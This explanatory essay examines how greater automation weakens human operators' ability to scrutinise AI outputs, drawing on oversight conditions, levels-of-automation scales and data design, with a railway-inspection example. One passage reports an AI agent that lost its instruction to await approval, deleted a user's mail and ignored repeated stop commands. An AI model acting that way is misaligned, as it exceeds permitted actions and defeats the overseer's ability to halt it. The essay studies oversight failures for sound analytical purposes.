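# How the degree of automation in AI systems limits human operators' ability to scrutinise outputs

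## What an operator needs in order to check an AI system's output

Organisations that use an AI system usually keep a person in charge of it. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which a program has already marked suspect regions, or a caseworker reviews benefit claims flagged by a risk score. Lawmakers and companies treat this person as a safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which an operator's skill and awareness decline as the automated system does more, until the operator is least ready to step in when it matters most. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to AI. Whether and how far it holds for AI systems depends on what an operator needs in order to check their output.

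An operator is the person who runs or supervises a system in use and has the job of checking its output. The term excludes the system's developers and the people it affects, such as patients, claimants or passengers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the user, who does a task with the system, from the overseer, who watches it for risks. It treats these as roles that one person can fill at once, as when a radiologist uses a diagnostic tool and overrides it when it errs. "Operator" here covers both roles.

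An output is whatever the system passes on: a score, a label, a recommendation, a text, a plan or an action. Scrutiny means judging whether a particular output is right, on grounds that do not come only from the system itself. These independent grounds matter most, because they separate scrutiny from agreement. According to internal records that ProPublica reviewed, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months through a system that let them do so without opening the patient's file. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which seems too little time to judge a medical question.

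Automation is the use of a machine to do part of a task that a person would otherwise do. The machine may gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. A system counts as more automated when the machine does later steps in this sequence and a larger share of each.

### An invented example: inspecting railway track

A railway has to find defects in its track, such as cracked rails or loose fastenings, and slow its trains until a crew has made repairs. It could organise this work in three ways.

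In design A, an inspector walks the line and applies written rules that set a speed limit for each type of crack. The inspector makes this judgement without a machine. A colleague who doubts the result can inspect the same spot using the same rules.

In design B, a camera mounted on a train photographs the track, and a classifier (a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort images) flags the segments that look defective. An inspector examines the flagged pictures and decides what to do about each, but nobody looks at the unflagged segments. The output is a flag, which the inspector can check by looking at the picture or sending someone out to the rail.

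In design C, several sensors feed a model that keeps learning while in use and imposes speed limits by itself. A supervisor in a control room sees the limits on a map and has the authority to lift them. By the time the supervisor looks at the output, trains are already slowing down, or running at full speed over a stretch where the model has imposed no limit.

### Checking one output and testing a system

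Before the railway adopts design B, its supplier will test the classifier. Suppose the supplier runs it on ten thousand photographs that experts have already labelled, and it detects 97% of the cracks. That result is useful to whoever decides whether to buy the classifier, but it does little to help an inspector decide whether the dark line across the rail in one flagged photograph is a crack or a shadow. An inspector who rejects one false flag also learns almost nothing about the overall error rate.

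*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a 2025 briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, treats the check on a running system as the most consequential kind of oversight, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. Gaube and colleagues add a slower kind of monitoring, in which developers study a system's aggregate behaviour over days or weeks, because a gradual loss of accuracy or a bias against one group may not be visible in any single decision.

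Testing also has limits, and they are greatest for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list in advance all the sequences of actions an agent might take, and that testing many-step behaviour takes far more resources than testing single answers. Summer Yue, whom Krebs on Security (2026) identifies as director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, encountered these limits in February 2026. She had tried an agent, OpenClaw, on what she called a toy inbox, instructing it to suggest deletions and do nothing until told, and it had worked well. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense its record of the conversation. According to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, her instruction was lost in the process,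 and the agent began deleting her mail.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Yue noticed at once, but that did not help her. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) is a useful starting point for explaining such failures. It takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power (some available action would avert the harm), epistemic access (they know of the danger and the action), self-control (they are able to go through with the action) and fitting intentions (they want to do so). On the paper's account, the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility.

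Effectiveness in this sense is a matter of degree, and how fully each condition must be met depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues leave open how to determine this. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding out why a check failed than for certifying that one will work.

**Power to change the result.** An operator needs a way to intervene that makes a real difference, such as a working stop button or the right to overrule a recommendation. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence because, for example, the stop button is broken or the workplace disregards what the operator does. Yue saw that the output was wrong and why it mattered, but her phone gave her only a pseudo-option. Between 6:01 and 6:03 in the evening she typed three orders to stop into it while the agent kept issuing delete commands, and in the end she had to run to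 the computer it was working on.

Operators can also lack the power to override an output for reasons unrelated to the software. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override the algorithm, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or even forbade them from doing so because they feared scrutiny from above.

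**Access to the relevant knowledge.** Operators need to know enough about a system to understand what it is doing, what could go wrong, and what would follow if they intervened. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) documents a case where operators lacked this knowledge. From 2013, the Dutch tax authorities scored applications for childcare benefit with a model that combined several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. The authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to a civil servant, who could label the applicant a fraudster. The civil servant was not told why the score was high, and so could not tell whether a suspicious document or the applicant's nationality had raised it. Tens of thousands of parents and children suffered in the affair, and the Dutch government resigned over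 it in January 2021.

The missing explanation was one of several faults. A reviewer who knew the reason for every score would still have worked under rules by which a family could lose all the benefits it had received because of a missing signature. The reviewer's agency also had to show that it could recover enough money to pay for its own fraud detection.

Operators need **self-control**, which Sterz and colleagues define as the ability to choose any course of action open to them and carry it through, including keeping their attention on the job. Exhaustion and boredom both weaken it. They give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander.

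A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 came close to that description. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, an Uber test car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly. Uber had designed the system not to brake automatically in such an emergency and relied on the operator to prevent the collision. The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

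It is debatable which condition she lacked. People choose to look at their phones, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. But it also listed Uber's inadequate measures against automation complacency, the drop in attention that occurs when a machine seems to be working well, as a contributing factor. Fatigue is a less ambiguous case. In November 2025, Electrek (2025) reported on a passenger's video of a Tesla robotaxi in San Francisco whose safety driver, the person responsible for the vehicle at all times, was asleep at the wheel. A single video doesn't show how often this happens.

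Operators also need fitting intentions, meaning that they must want to do the job, and their employer can make that difficult. Futurism, drawing on an investigation by the health news site STAT, reported that managers at the insurer UnitedHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep patients' nursing-home stays within three per cent of the length an algorithm had predicted. The next year the margin shrank to less than one per cent, and staff who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. When staff are hardly ever allowed to disagree with the algorithm, their checks no longer serve the patient, however much they know. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use the tool to decide on coverage.

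Experimental evidence supports the same conclusion, even where participants faced no threat of dismissal. The EDPS summarises experiments on hiring and lending decisions that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals. Participants were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

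These conditions overlap more than the list suggests. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) counts threats from another person as a loss of self-control, which would put part of the insurance case under self-control. People with less power also seem to feel that they know less. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing a drone that crashed felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, when they had no meaningful choice. The finding leaves open whether they actually understood less.

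### The argument that automation reduces scrutiny

None of these cases proves that automation as such was to blame. Bad management and broken controls can ruin a check on a very simple system. The claim that more automation leaves operators less able to scrutinise outputs is a general one, and it needs an argument with separate steps:

1. Choices about sensing, data and learning help settle which parts of a task the machine does.
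2. The more of the task the machine does, the less the operator sees of it, practises it and attends to it.
3. Scrutiny of an output needs that sight, practice and attention.
4. So more automation leaves less scrutiny.

The argument covers knowledge and self-control but not power or intentions, so it could be sound and still not account for Yue's inbox or the Polish advisers.

Evidence for premise 1 comes from records of how people built and deployed particular systems, such as design documents, audits and accident reports. The Dutch model's score determined which applications a civil servant would ever see, and Uber's engineers decided that braking in an emergency was a human task. Records like these can establish what happened in one system. They also show that engineers do not decide alone, which is why the premise is worded modestly ("help settle"). In Austin, Tesla moved its safety monitors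 from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, where they keep a finger on a kill switch, simply because regulators there allow it, as Electrek notes.

Premise 2 combines claims that need different kinds of study. Researchers can mostly establish what an operator sees by looking at the screen and the workflow. To find out whether skill fades, they need to follow people over months or years, or compare them before and after automation. Attention is easier to study in a laboratory, where researchers can hold the task fixed, vary how much of it the machine does, and count the errors that people catch. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of skill loss, software developers' reports of feeling distant from the code they must review, and an early finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. These sources deserve unequal weight. The developers' reports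 are evidence of what overseeing feels like, and brain connectivity is at most indirect evidence of the ability to spot a mistake. Only comparisons across different amounts of automation directly test whether operators become less able to scrutinise outputs as automation increases.

Premise 3 is partly true by definition, since someone who has only the output cannot scrutinise it. How much of the task a person needs to see, and whether they must have practised it, are empirical questions. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the operator searches for cues that something is wrong and succeeds if the cues are available and the operator notices and correctly interprets them. Experiments can test this by supplying or withholding a cue and counting the errors people find. Some of the cues Gaube and colleagues list, such as a mismatch between the system's output and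 an external benchmark, do not obviously require the operator to have ever done the task by hand.

The conclusion follows only if operators lose what they need to scrutinise the particular output, and nothing makes up for the loss. The inspector in design B no longer walks the line, and so no longer feels a loose sleeper underfoot, but has a close-up picture of every flagged segment and more time to study it. Sterz and colleagues list preselecting cases for review, itself a form of automation, among the things that can improve an operator's knowledge, because a shorter list allows a closer look. The Dutch risk model also preselected cases, but its reviewers did not have the reasons for the selection.

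## Degree of automation: levels, stages and their critics

The argument that automation reduces scrutiny depends on a way to compare how much of a task different systems do. Most scales now in use derive from a 1978 report on undersea robots.

### Ten levels for a single decision

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Nobody could yet build a robot able to do such work alone. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels of automation to gain some of the benefits of autonomy without a fully autonomous machine. In the condensed form that most later authors reproduce, the ten levels divide a decision between a person and a computer as follows.

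| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Finds the options, chooses and acts |
| 2 to 4 | Offers options: a complete set at level 2, a few at level 3, one at level 4 | Chooses |
| 5 | Suggests an action and carries it out if the person agrees | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its chosen action after a limited time | Can veto the action before the time runs out |
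| 7 to 9 | Acts, then reports: always at level 7, on request at level 8, only in cases it selects itself at level 9 | Learns of the action afterwards, if at all |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

Up to level 4, the computer does not act until the operator chooses an action. At level 5, the operator can only approve or reject the action the computer proposes. If the operator is not paying attention, the action does not go ahead at level 5, but it does at level 6. From level 7 onwards, the computer acts before anyone can judge the output, so a correct objection can at best lead to a repair. The control-room supervisor in railway design C works at level 7, because the map shows speed limits that are already in force.

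The levels describe who has authority over the action, and their order can be a misleading guide to what the operator knows. Johnson and colleagues note that at the lower levels the computer supplies the options. If it filters them and the person has no other way to find out what it left out, it is unclear who holds the power. An operator at level 3 who sees three filtered options may be less able to notice a mistake than one at level 6 who has the raw sensor readings and ten minutes to object.

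The original table was more careful than later versions. It ran to three pages, listed the person's functions and the computer's in separate columns, and linked them with arrows. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later authors cut it to ten lines, mostly about the computer, and applied it to whole systems. In 2000 Sheridan said he was surprised that people had taken the levels so seriously. Johnson and colleagues noticed a gap even in the full version. At level 6 the computer must inform the person in time to stop the action, but the table's list of functions doesn't include "stop".

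### Four stages of a task

A single list of levels does not distinguish how much the machine does from which part of the task it does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated the two in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divided a task into four functions that a machine can perform: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can have a different level at each stage.

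In a hospital, for instance, a monitor might pick out abnormal readings, a program might combine them into a diagnosis, a second program might recommend a drug, and a pump might deliver it. The hospital could automate the diagnosis completely and leave the treatment to a doctor. The ten levels proposed in 1978 mostly subdivide the third stage, the choice of what to do.

The stages matter for scrutiny because people usually check the output of one stage against information from the stage before. A doctor who doubts the recommended drug goes back to the diagnosis and, if that seems doubtful too, to the readings. If a machine also selected the readings, the doctor has to look for independent evidence outside the system, perhaps by examining the patient.

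Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it, and can create new demands for coordination. They therefore wanted designers to judge a design first by its effects on human performance, and only then by matters such as the machine's reliability and the harm a wrong decision could do. Their model gives designers a way to describe the options, but only observation of people at work can establish whether a given combination of stages and levels leaves a person able to catch errors.

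### Ranking the track-inspection designs

The term "degree of automation" combines stage and level into one ranking. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, recount how they had earlier pooled 18 experiments and found that higher degrees of automation went with better routine performance but worse performance when the automation failed. To combine experiments on different machines, Onnasch and her co-authors had to decide which of two systems was the more automated. They relied on three postulates, each of which holds other factors equal:

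1. A higher level of automation within a stage is more automation.
2. Automation of a later stage is more automation.
3. It follows that a combination of higher levels and a greater number of automated stages is more automation.

These postulates can rank systems by degree of automation but not measure the differences between them, so they cannot show that one system is twice as automated as another, or that one step up the ranking is larger than the next.

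The three railway designs are easy to rank in this way.

| Stage | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Inspector walks the line | Camera photographs the track | Sensors collect readings |
| Analysing it | Inspector judges the crack | Classifier sorts all pictures; inspector re-examines the flagged ones | Model |
| Selecting an action | Inspector, using written rules | Inspector | Model |
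| Carrying it out | Inspector | Inspector | Model |

At every stage, the machine does at least as much in B as in A, and at least as much in C as in B, so C is the most automated and A the least.

The entries for design B, however, describe only the flagged segments. The classifier doesn't send unflagged segments to an inspector, so trains keep running over them at full speed. For most of the track, then, the machine has in effect selected the action, which is to do nothing, and the inspector has no chance to scrutinise that decision. The Dutch benefits model had the same structure. Giving such a system a single level of automation at each stage obscures how much the operator's position differs between flagged and unflagged cases.

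Some pairs of systems cannot be ranked by degree of automation. Suppose that in design D a program analyses every photograph and gives the inspector a list of cracked segments without pictures, and the inspector sets all the speed limits. In design E the program only sharpens the photographs. The inspector decides what is a crack, and the program then suggests a speed limit that the inspector can ignore. Design D has a higher level of automation at an earlier stage, while E has a lower level at a later stage. Ranking them would require measuring stages and levels in common units, which Onnasch and her co-authors doubted was possible. None of their 18 experiments involved such a comparison.

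The claim that more automation means less scrutiny therefore yields no prediction about D and E. Yet the inspector in E seems better placed to catch a wrong output, because that inspector has seen the photograph. The ranking does not record what evidence is on the screen.

### Loops, cars and the right to act

Policy documents often use simpler scales. The OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems has four levels of "action autonomy". At the lowest level, the system cannot act on its output, which a person can use or ignore. With a human in the loop, the system acts if the person agrees. With a human on the loop, it acts unless the person vetoes the action. With a human out of the loop, it acts without human involvement.

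This scale measures the permission a system needs before it acts. It resembles the upper part of the 1978 list but does not distinguish between kinds of after-the-fact reporting. The OECD classifies data and models under separate criteria, so the action-autonomy level alone does not indicate what the person can see or how long they have to look. Cigna's doctors were in the loop in this sense even though they rejected claims almost instantly.

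"Out of the loop" has two meanings. In policy, it describes a decision in which no human takes part. In psychology, it describes an operator who has lost track of the situation because a machine has been doing the task. A person whose approval the system requires can therefore be in the loop in the policy sense but out of it in the psychological sense.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, has a similar four-level scale that also ends with the human out of the loop. Unlike the OECD's levels, its intermediate levels describe people as having a comprehensive overview of the application's operations and insight into them. This is closer to what scrutiny requires, but assigning a system to a level does not give users that insight, so someone would have to check whether they have it.

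In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has used three categories for future urban aircraft, with the human within, on or over the loop. Kaliardos (2022), writing from inside the agency in *Enough Fluff*, objects that the boundaries are unclear. "On the loop" means supervisory control, which can cover almost any mixture of steering and watching. Alerts that prompt a pilot to act could belong in all three categories. The human is meant to monitor actively when on the loop and passively when over it, but the definitions don't make clear where active monitoring ends.

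The best-known industrial scale, from the vehicle engineering standards body SAE International, runs from 0 to 5. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car controls either its speed or its steering, and at level 2 it controls both. At level 3 the car also takes over the safety-critical work in certain conditions, with a driver ready to resume control when the car signals. A level 4 car drives itself in set areas and weather conditions, and a level 5 car drives itself everywhere.

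Kaliardos shows how much the SAE scale compresses into six levels. The scale draws on three driving functions: controlling speed, steering, and detecting and responding to events. Each has a normal mode and a fallback mode for when something goes wrong, which makes six combinations. Each combination also involves judging whether conditions suit the function, which makes 12, and separating decisions from actions makes 24. A designer could assign each of the 24 to the human or the machine, and the assignment could change during a journey. Kaliardos accepts that a simple scheme may suit the standard's stated purpose, which is to describe vehicles rather than prescribe how to build them.

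Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that the scale excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though these systems intervene in the speed and steering that its levels cover.

SAE's levels measure how driving work is divided, but not what the driver can perceive of a developing problem. They also treat detecting an event and responding to it as one function, although Uber split the two between the software and the operator in its test car in Tempe. The division of work also does not determine which controls a supervisor has. Tesla's safety monitors in Austin lost access to the steering wheel and pedals when they changed seats, though the software's share of the driving could have stayed the same.

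### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

An AI agent may carry out hundreds of steps, so a scale built around a single decision fits it poorly. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) instead define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and name each level after the role left to the user.

| Role of the user | Division of work | What the user can still do |
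|---|---|---|
| Operator | User plans; agent helps on request | Direct the whole workflow |
| Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| Consultant | Agent leads and seeks the user's views | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| Approver | Agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs consent | Approve, reject or supply missing information |
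| Observer | Agent plans and does everything | Read the activity log or use an emergency off-switch |

People in all five roles are operators in the broad sense, but Feng and colleagues use the word only for the first. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to classify and test agents, places these roles beside earlier levels proposed by Morris and co-authors, whose labels clash with Feng's because "consultant" and "collaborator" describe the AI. On the Morris scale, a person calls on a "consultant" system for help, whereas on Feng's scale the agent leads and consults the person.

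The scale treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can limit a very capable agent's autonomy by making it consult the user before each action, or let a weak agent run unattended on simple tasks. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs many calculations in the background without supervision. These distinctions imply that a better model does not by itself force the operator into a more distant role.

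The paper compares the levels by giving the same agent the same request at each one, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At the collaborator level, the user reads and edits the plan, does the data analysis and can see the agent's work in a shared document. Helping to produce the report gives the user grounds for judging it. At the approver level, the agent shows its plan without inviting comments, chooses the datasets itself, and asks the user for passwords and for approval of the report's format. The user gives several approvals, but none concerns whether the agent chose the right data.

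Feng and colleagues recognise the danger of "meaningless rubber stamping" at this level and leave open how to prevent it. They also acknowledge that an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may fail to recognise which ones are consequential.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that independent bodies issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates. An evaluator would first run the agent on test tasks with no user involvement, then add approvals, then consultation and so on, until its results passed a set threshold. This measures how much human involvement the agent needs to succeed, but not whether the human could tell success from failure. An agent could qualify for the approver level with a user who approved every request unread, as long as enough of the results were good.

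The paper itself gives a reason to be cautious about inferring risk from an agent's level. An agent that can earn money by itself only after a user clicks "approve" has similar risks to one that needs no click. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) nevertheless adopts the five levels to sort agents by risk, with stricter governance at the higher ones. That seems sensible as a first sort, but it does not mean that lower levels need little attention. *Defining AI Agents* warns of over-reliance even among users of level 1 agents on the scale by Morris and co-authors.

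An agent can also stop operating at its intended level while it is running. Summer Yue was an approver until OpenClaw lost her instruction to wait for her approval, and she then became an observer.

### Whether automation has to reduce control

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the single line from human control to computer automation, which all these scales share, leads designers to believe that they must give up one to get the other. He puts the two on separate axes. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control, because they must act faster than a person could. Riding a bicycle or playing the piano involves high human control and little automation, while a clock or a mousetrap has little of either. He is most interested in systems with high levels of both, such as surgical robots that let a surgeon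 make finer incisions in organs that are hard to reach.

He also marks regions on the two axes where there is too much automation or too much human control. His example of too much automation is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which depended on a single sensor. Boeing left the software out of the user manual and did not train pilots to override it. People with too much control can make fatal mistakes that a simple interlock would prevent. Aircraft, for example, block reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear indicates that the plane is on the ground.

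This objection exposes a circularity that the argument about scrutiny has to avoid. On the 1978 scale, a higher level often means that the person has less say, so the claim that more automation reduces human control is often true by definition. The claim about scrutiny is different, because the levels are defined without reference to an operator's knowledge, skill or attention. Whether those decline as the level rises is an empirical question.

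Shneiderman's examples show that high automation and high human control can coexist, but not how often designers can achieve both. He also places complex, poorly understood tasks in the high-automation, high-control category but calls them a research frontier, so for those tasks the combination is still a goal. His second axis measures control, not the ability to judge an output. A surgeon can watch the robot make an incision, but a caseworker with full authority to overrule a risk score may have nothing comparable to observe.

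### Whether levels are a useful concept

Other critics doubt that the automation in real machines forms a hierarchy of levels. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report by an FAA working group on how airlines use automated flight systems. Several airlines first defined levels of automation as a strict hierarchy in their policies. They changed their minds with experience, because pilots can select the autopilot, the automatic throttle, the flight director (which displays guidance for the pilot to follow) and the flight management system separately and in many combinations. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation.

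Kaliardos draws the same lesson from this experience, and adds that the FAA does not use automation levels when it approves aircraft designs. Its specialists may examine hundreds of functions and subfunctions, including how they interact and the assumptions about the pilot built into each one. A single level for the whole aircraft would hide the details they need. He is particularly wary of proposals to tie pilot qualifications for drone operations to broad levels of automation.

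Jamieson and Skraaning's second example comes from oil drilling. At an engineering workshop in 2014, a software architect from the drilling company Schlumberger asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. He said his technical group considered the concept unfit for designing drilling automation. Silence at one workshop is weak evidence, and the airline case is stronger because the airlines had tried to work with levels and given them up.

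One complaint about levels of automation is that they give designers little guidance. While working on concepts for highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and colleagues had to decide whether operators should deal with many automated components or with one program that represented them all. They also had to decide whether one crew member should communicate with the automation or the whole crew should follow the exchange. The research on levels did not help them with either question. Both questions matter for scrutiny. For example, a colleague who can follow the exchange may notice an error that the person conducting it misses.

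David Kaber, an engineer whose research helped to develop such scales, accepts much of this criticism but wants to improve levels rather than abandon them. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he argues that levels are handy and that designers should keep them until they have a replacement, and he cites SAE's adoption of a scale as evidence that they are useful. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) calls for more detailed levels that describe what happens to a person's performance, workload and awareness in normal and abnormal conditions. He would use simple levels early in the design process to identify possible divisions of work, then bring in other methods as the design becomes more concrete.

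Jamieson and Skraaning reply that researchers have had 65 years to make levels of automation predictive. More detailed levels would need large amounts of data on human performance in specific settings, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the field can ever collect enough. They suspect that the concept itself is at fault. They also object that, by their count, only four of the 18 pooled experiments used participants who were not students, and those four gave little support to the predicted effects.

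In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) had already answered some of Kaber's doubts by proposing ways to simplify and elaborate the degree-of-automation model. In their later reply to Jamieson and Skraaning, Wickens and colleagues concede that too few studies have involved real operators in complex workplaces. They deny that the critics have shown that the model fails there, and say its application to such settings remains an open issue.

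Defenders and critics of levels-of-automation scales are partly arguing about different uses. A scale that is too coarse for designing a cockpit can still rank two experimental conditions that differ in only one respect. Testing whether more automation limits operators' scrutiny requires only that ranking. Aircraft and complex AI agents have to be compared function by function, and for some functions it will be impossible to say which system is more automated.

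In a response to Kaber's original article, as Kaber summarises it, Naikar objects that levels describe who does what in a system, when a designer also needs to know who can do what. Finer levels would not solve this problem. Two control rooms could divide the work with their machines in the same way, but only one might have staff able to recognise a bad output and do the job themselves.

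## Sensing and data: what reaches the operator

An operator needs evidence about the case to recognise a bad output. Other people have usually decided in advance what that evidence will be, when they bought a sensor, set a threshold or defined the fields of a database. These choices automate the first two stages of a task, acquiring and analysing information, though hardly any of the people involved would call them automation; a railway that fits cameras to its trains, for example, probably thinks of it as buying equipment.

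The data criteria in the OECD (2022) framework help to identify these choices. Assessors ask whether people, sensors or both collected the data, and whether the data came from experts, people who knowingly provided them, observation, simulation or calculations on other data. They also ask how often the data change, how structured they are, and whether they are accurate, complete and representative enough for the purpose. These criteria all concern what goes into the system, and none covers whether the person who receives the output can get back to the data behind it, which scrutiny depends on.

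### From walking the line to reading a list

The inspector in railway design A notices things that nobody asked about, such as a blocked drain, while a camera pointed at the rail records only the rail. When sensors replace human observation, the operator loses this incidental evidence and can no longer stop and look at something from another angle.

American railways are now making part of this change. US rules generally require inspectors to check main lines by eye twice a week. In December 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), which regulates rail safety, allowed railways to cut this to once a week if they also run an automated measuring vehicle over the track at least once a month. The industry's trade association had asked for two visual inspections a month. Unions objected that experienced inspectors are especially valuable at switches and other complicated trackwork, and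 the monthly measuring runs do not have to cover crossovers or diverging routes.

An inspector can look at a photograph and see what the classifier had to work with, but many sensors use signals that people cannot read unaided. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return, and radar does the same with radio waves. Nobody can recognise a bicycle from a list of return times, so the operator depends on software to turn the signal into a shape and cannot judge the raw evidence by eye. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives a military example in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). Some loitering weapons, which are a cross between a missile and a drone, can find enemy radars by matching a radio signature programmed in advance. A supervisor with a video feed might see the site but could not perceive the signal that made it a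 target.

Training can restore some of this ability. Under the US waiver, a qualified person must review the measuring vehicle's data and may reject a reading if the trace shows it is an error. One example is a sudden jump in the measured distance between the rails at a "frog", the component where two rails cross.

Engineers often merge several sensors into one estimate, which is called sensor fusion. Suppose the railway adds an ultrasonic probe to its camera and averages the two into a single probability that a segment is cracked. If the camera's classifier gives 10% and the probe gives 90%, the average is 50%, the same as if both had given 50%. An inspector would want to treat these cases differently, because the first might be a crack inside the rail, where no camera could photograph it, or a broken probe. But an operator who sees only the average can't tell that the sensors disagree,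 and disagreement is often the best available sign that something is wrong.

Actual fusion rules are more complex than an average. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software in Uber's test car in Tempe combined lidar, radar and camera data, giving some tracking methods priority over others and accounting for how recent each observation was. If two sensors tend to make different mistakes, combining them usually gives a more accurate estimate than either alone, but it can also make the output harder to check.

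Filtering removes data before anyone sees them, but it is hard to avoid in a large system. If the railway photographs 10,000 segments of track and an inspector spends 30 seconds on each picture, viewing them all takes about 83 hours, or roughly two working weeks. If the classifier flags 200 pictures, the inspector can view those in 100 minutes.

As before, nobody looks at the other 9,800. Suppose that 100 segments are really cracked and the classifier finds 97 of them, the detection rate its supplier reported. Three cracks then remain among the unflagged pictures, and someone would have to look at pictures for almost 82 hours to be sure of finding them. The inspector can notice a false alarm but not a miss. If the railway deletes the unflagged pictures to save storage, nobody can find the misses later either. (Whether inspectors look hard enough at the pictures they do receive is a separate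 problem.)

Sensor equipment can process data before the operator's organisation receives it. In the Tempe car, the lidar manufacturer's processing unit and the radars' own units processed the signals before passing them to Uber's software. A company in that position may not know exactly what its supplier's equipment treats as noise.

### Variables, categories, labels and proxies

A system's data model is the set of variables, categories and labels it uses to represent the world. (The OECD uses the term more narrowly, for the predefined format of structured data.) The data model limits which errors people can notice from the system's records. If it has no variable for something, the records will not show mistakes about it.

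The US track waiver illustrates this well because the regulator had to write down its data model. The waiver's two safety metrics count only six kinds of measurement: the distance between the rails, their vertical and sideways evenness, the difference in height between them, how quickly that difference changes along the track, and the speed limit that a curve can support. These measurements can miss a crack in a rail that is still in the right place. Railways must also report defects that inspectors find by eye, but those do not count towards the metrics, which decide whether a railway must return to twice-weekly inspections. Draft legislation before the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) singles out inspection methods with this kind of gap, those that do not detect all the conditions federal rules recognise as unsafe.

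Sorting measurements into categories also involves judgement. Under the waiver, a measurement counts as a defect if trains would have to run at least one speed class slower for the track to meet the standards. The same bent rail may therefore be a defect on a fast line but acceptable on a slow one. The Federal Railroad Administration saw that a railway could impose a temporary speed limit just before the measuring run, record fewer defects, and lift the limit afterwards without repairing anything. The waiver forbids this, but an analyst who had only the defect count could not tell it from real maintenance.

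The regulator's main aim is to prevent derailments, and the defect count is also a proxy for that risk. Derailments are too rare to guide weekly decisions, so the regulator requires railways to stay at or below 2.0 geometry defects per 100 miles tested, and 0.1 for the more serious ones. Railways must also report every derailment on the waiver lines within 24 hours and investigate any that the track caused. Those reports make it possible to check whether the defect count still follows the risk. Many operators have no such feedback; a lender, for instance, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

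Proxies in data about people can be harder to spot. The OECD mentions the concern that AI systems can infer personal facts from variables such as purchase history or location. A caseworker who sees a postcode among the inputs may not realise how much it reveals about income or ethnicity, and so may not question a score that relies on it.

A system trained on labelled data inherits the choices of the people who made the labels. Suppose the experts who labelled the railway's training pictures could choose only "crack" or "no crack". They would have had to label a picture of an intact rail over washed-out ground "no crack", and a classifier trained on those labels will tend to pass such places as clear. If one does reach an inspector, whose screen offers only "confirm crack" and "reject", the inspector has no way to record the washout. The accurate answer is "reject", so the railway's statistics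 will show a false alarm on a segment where a train might derail.

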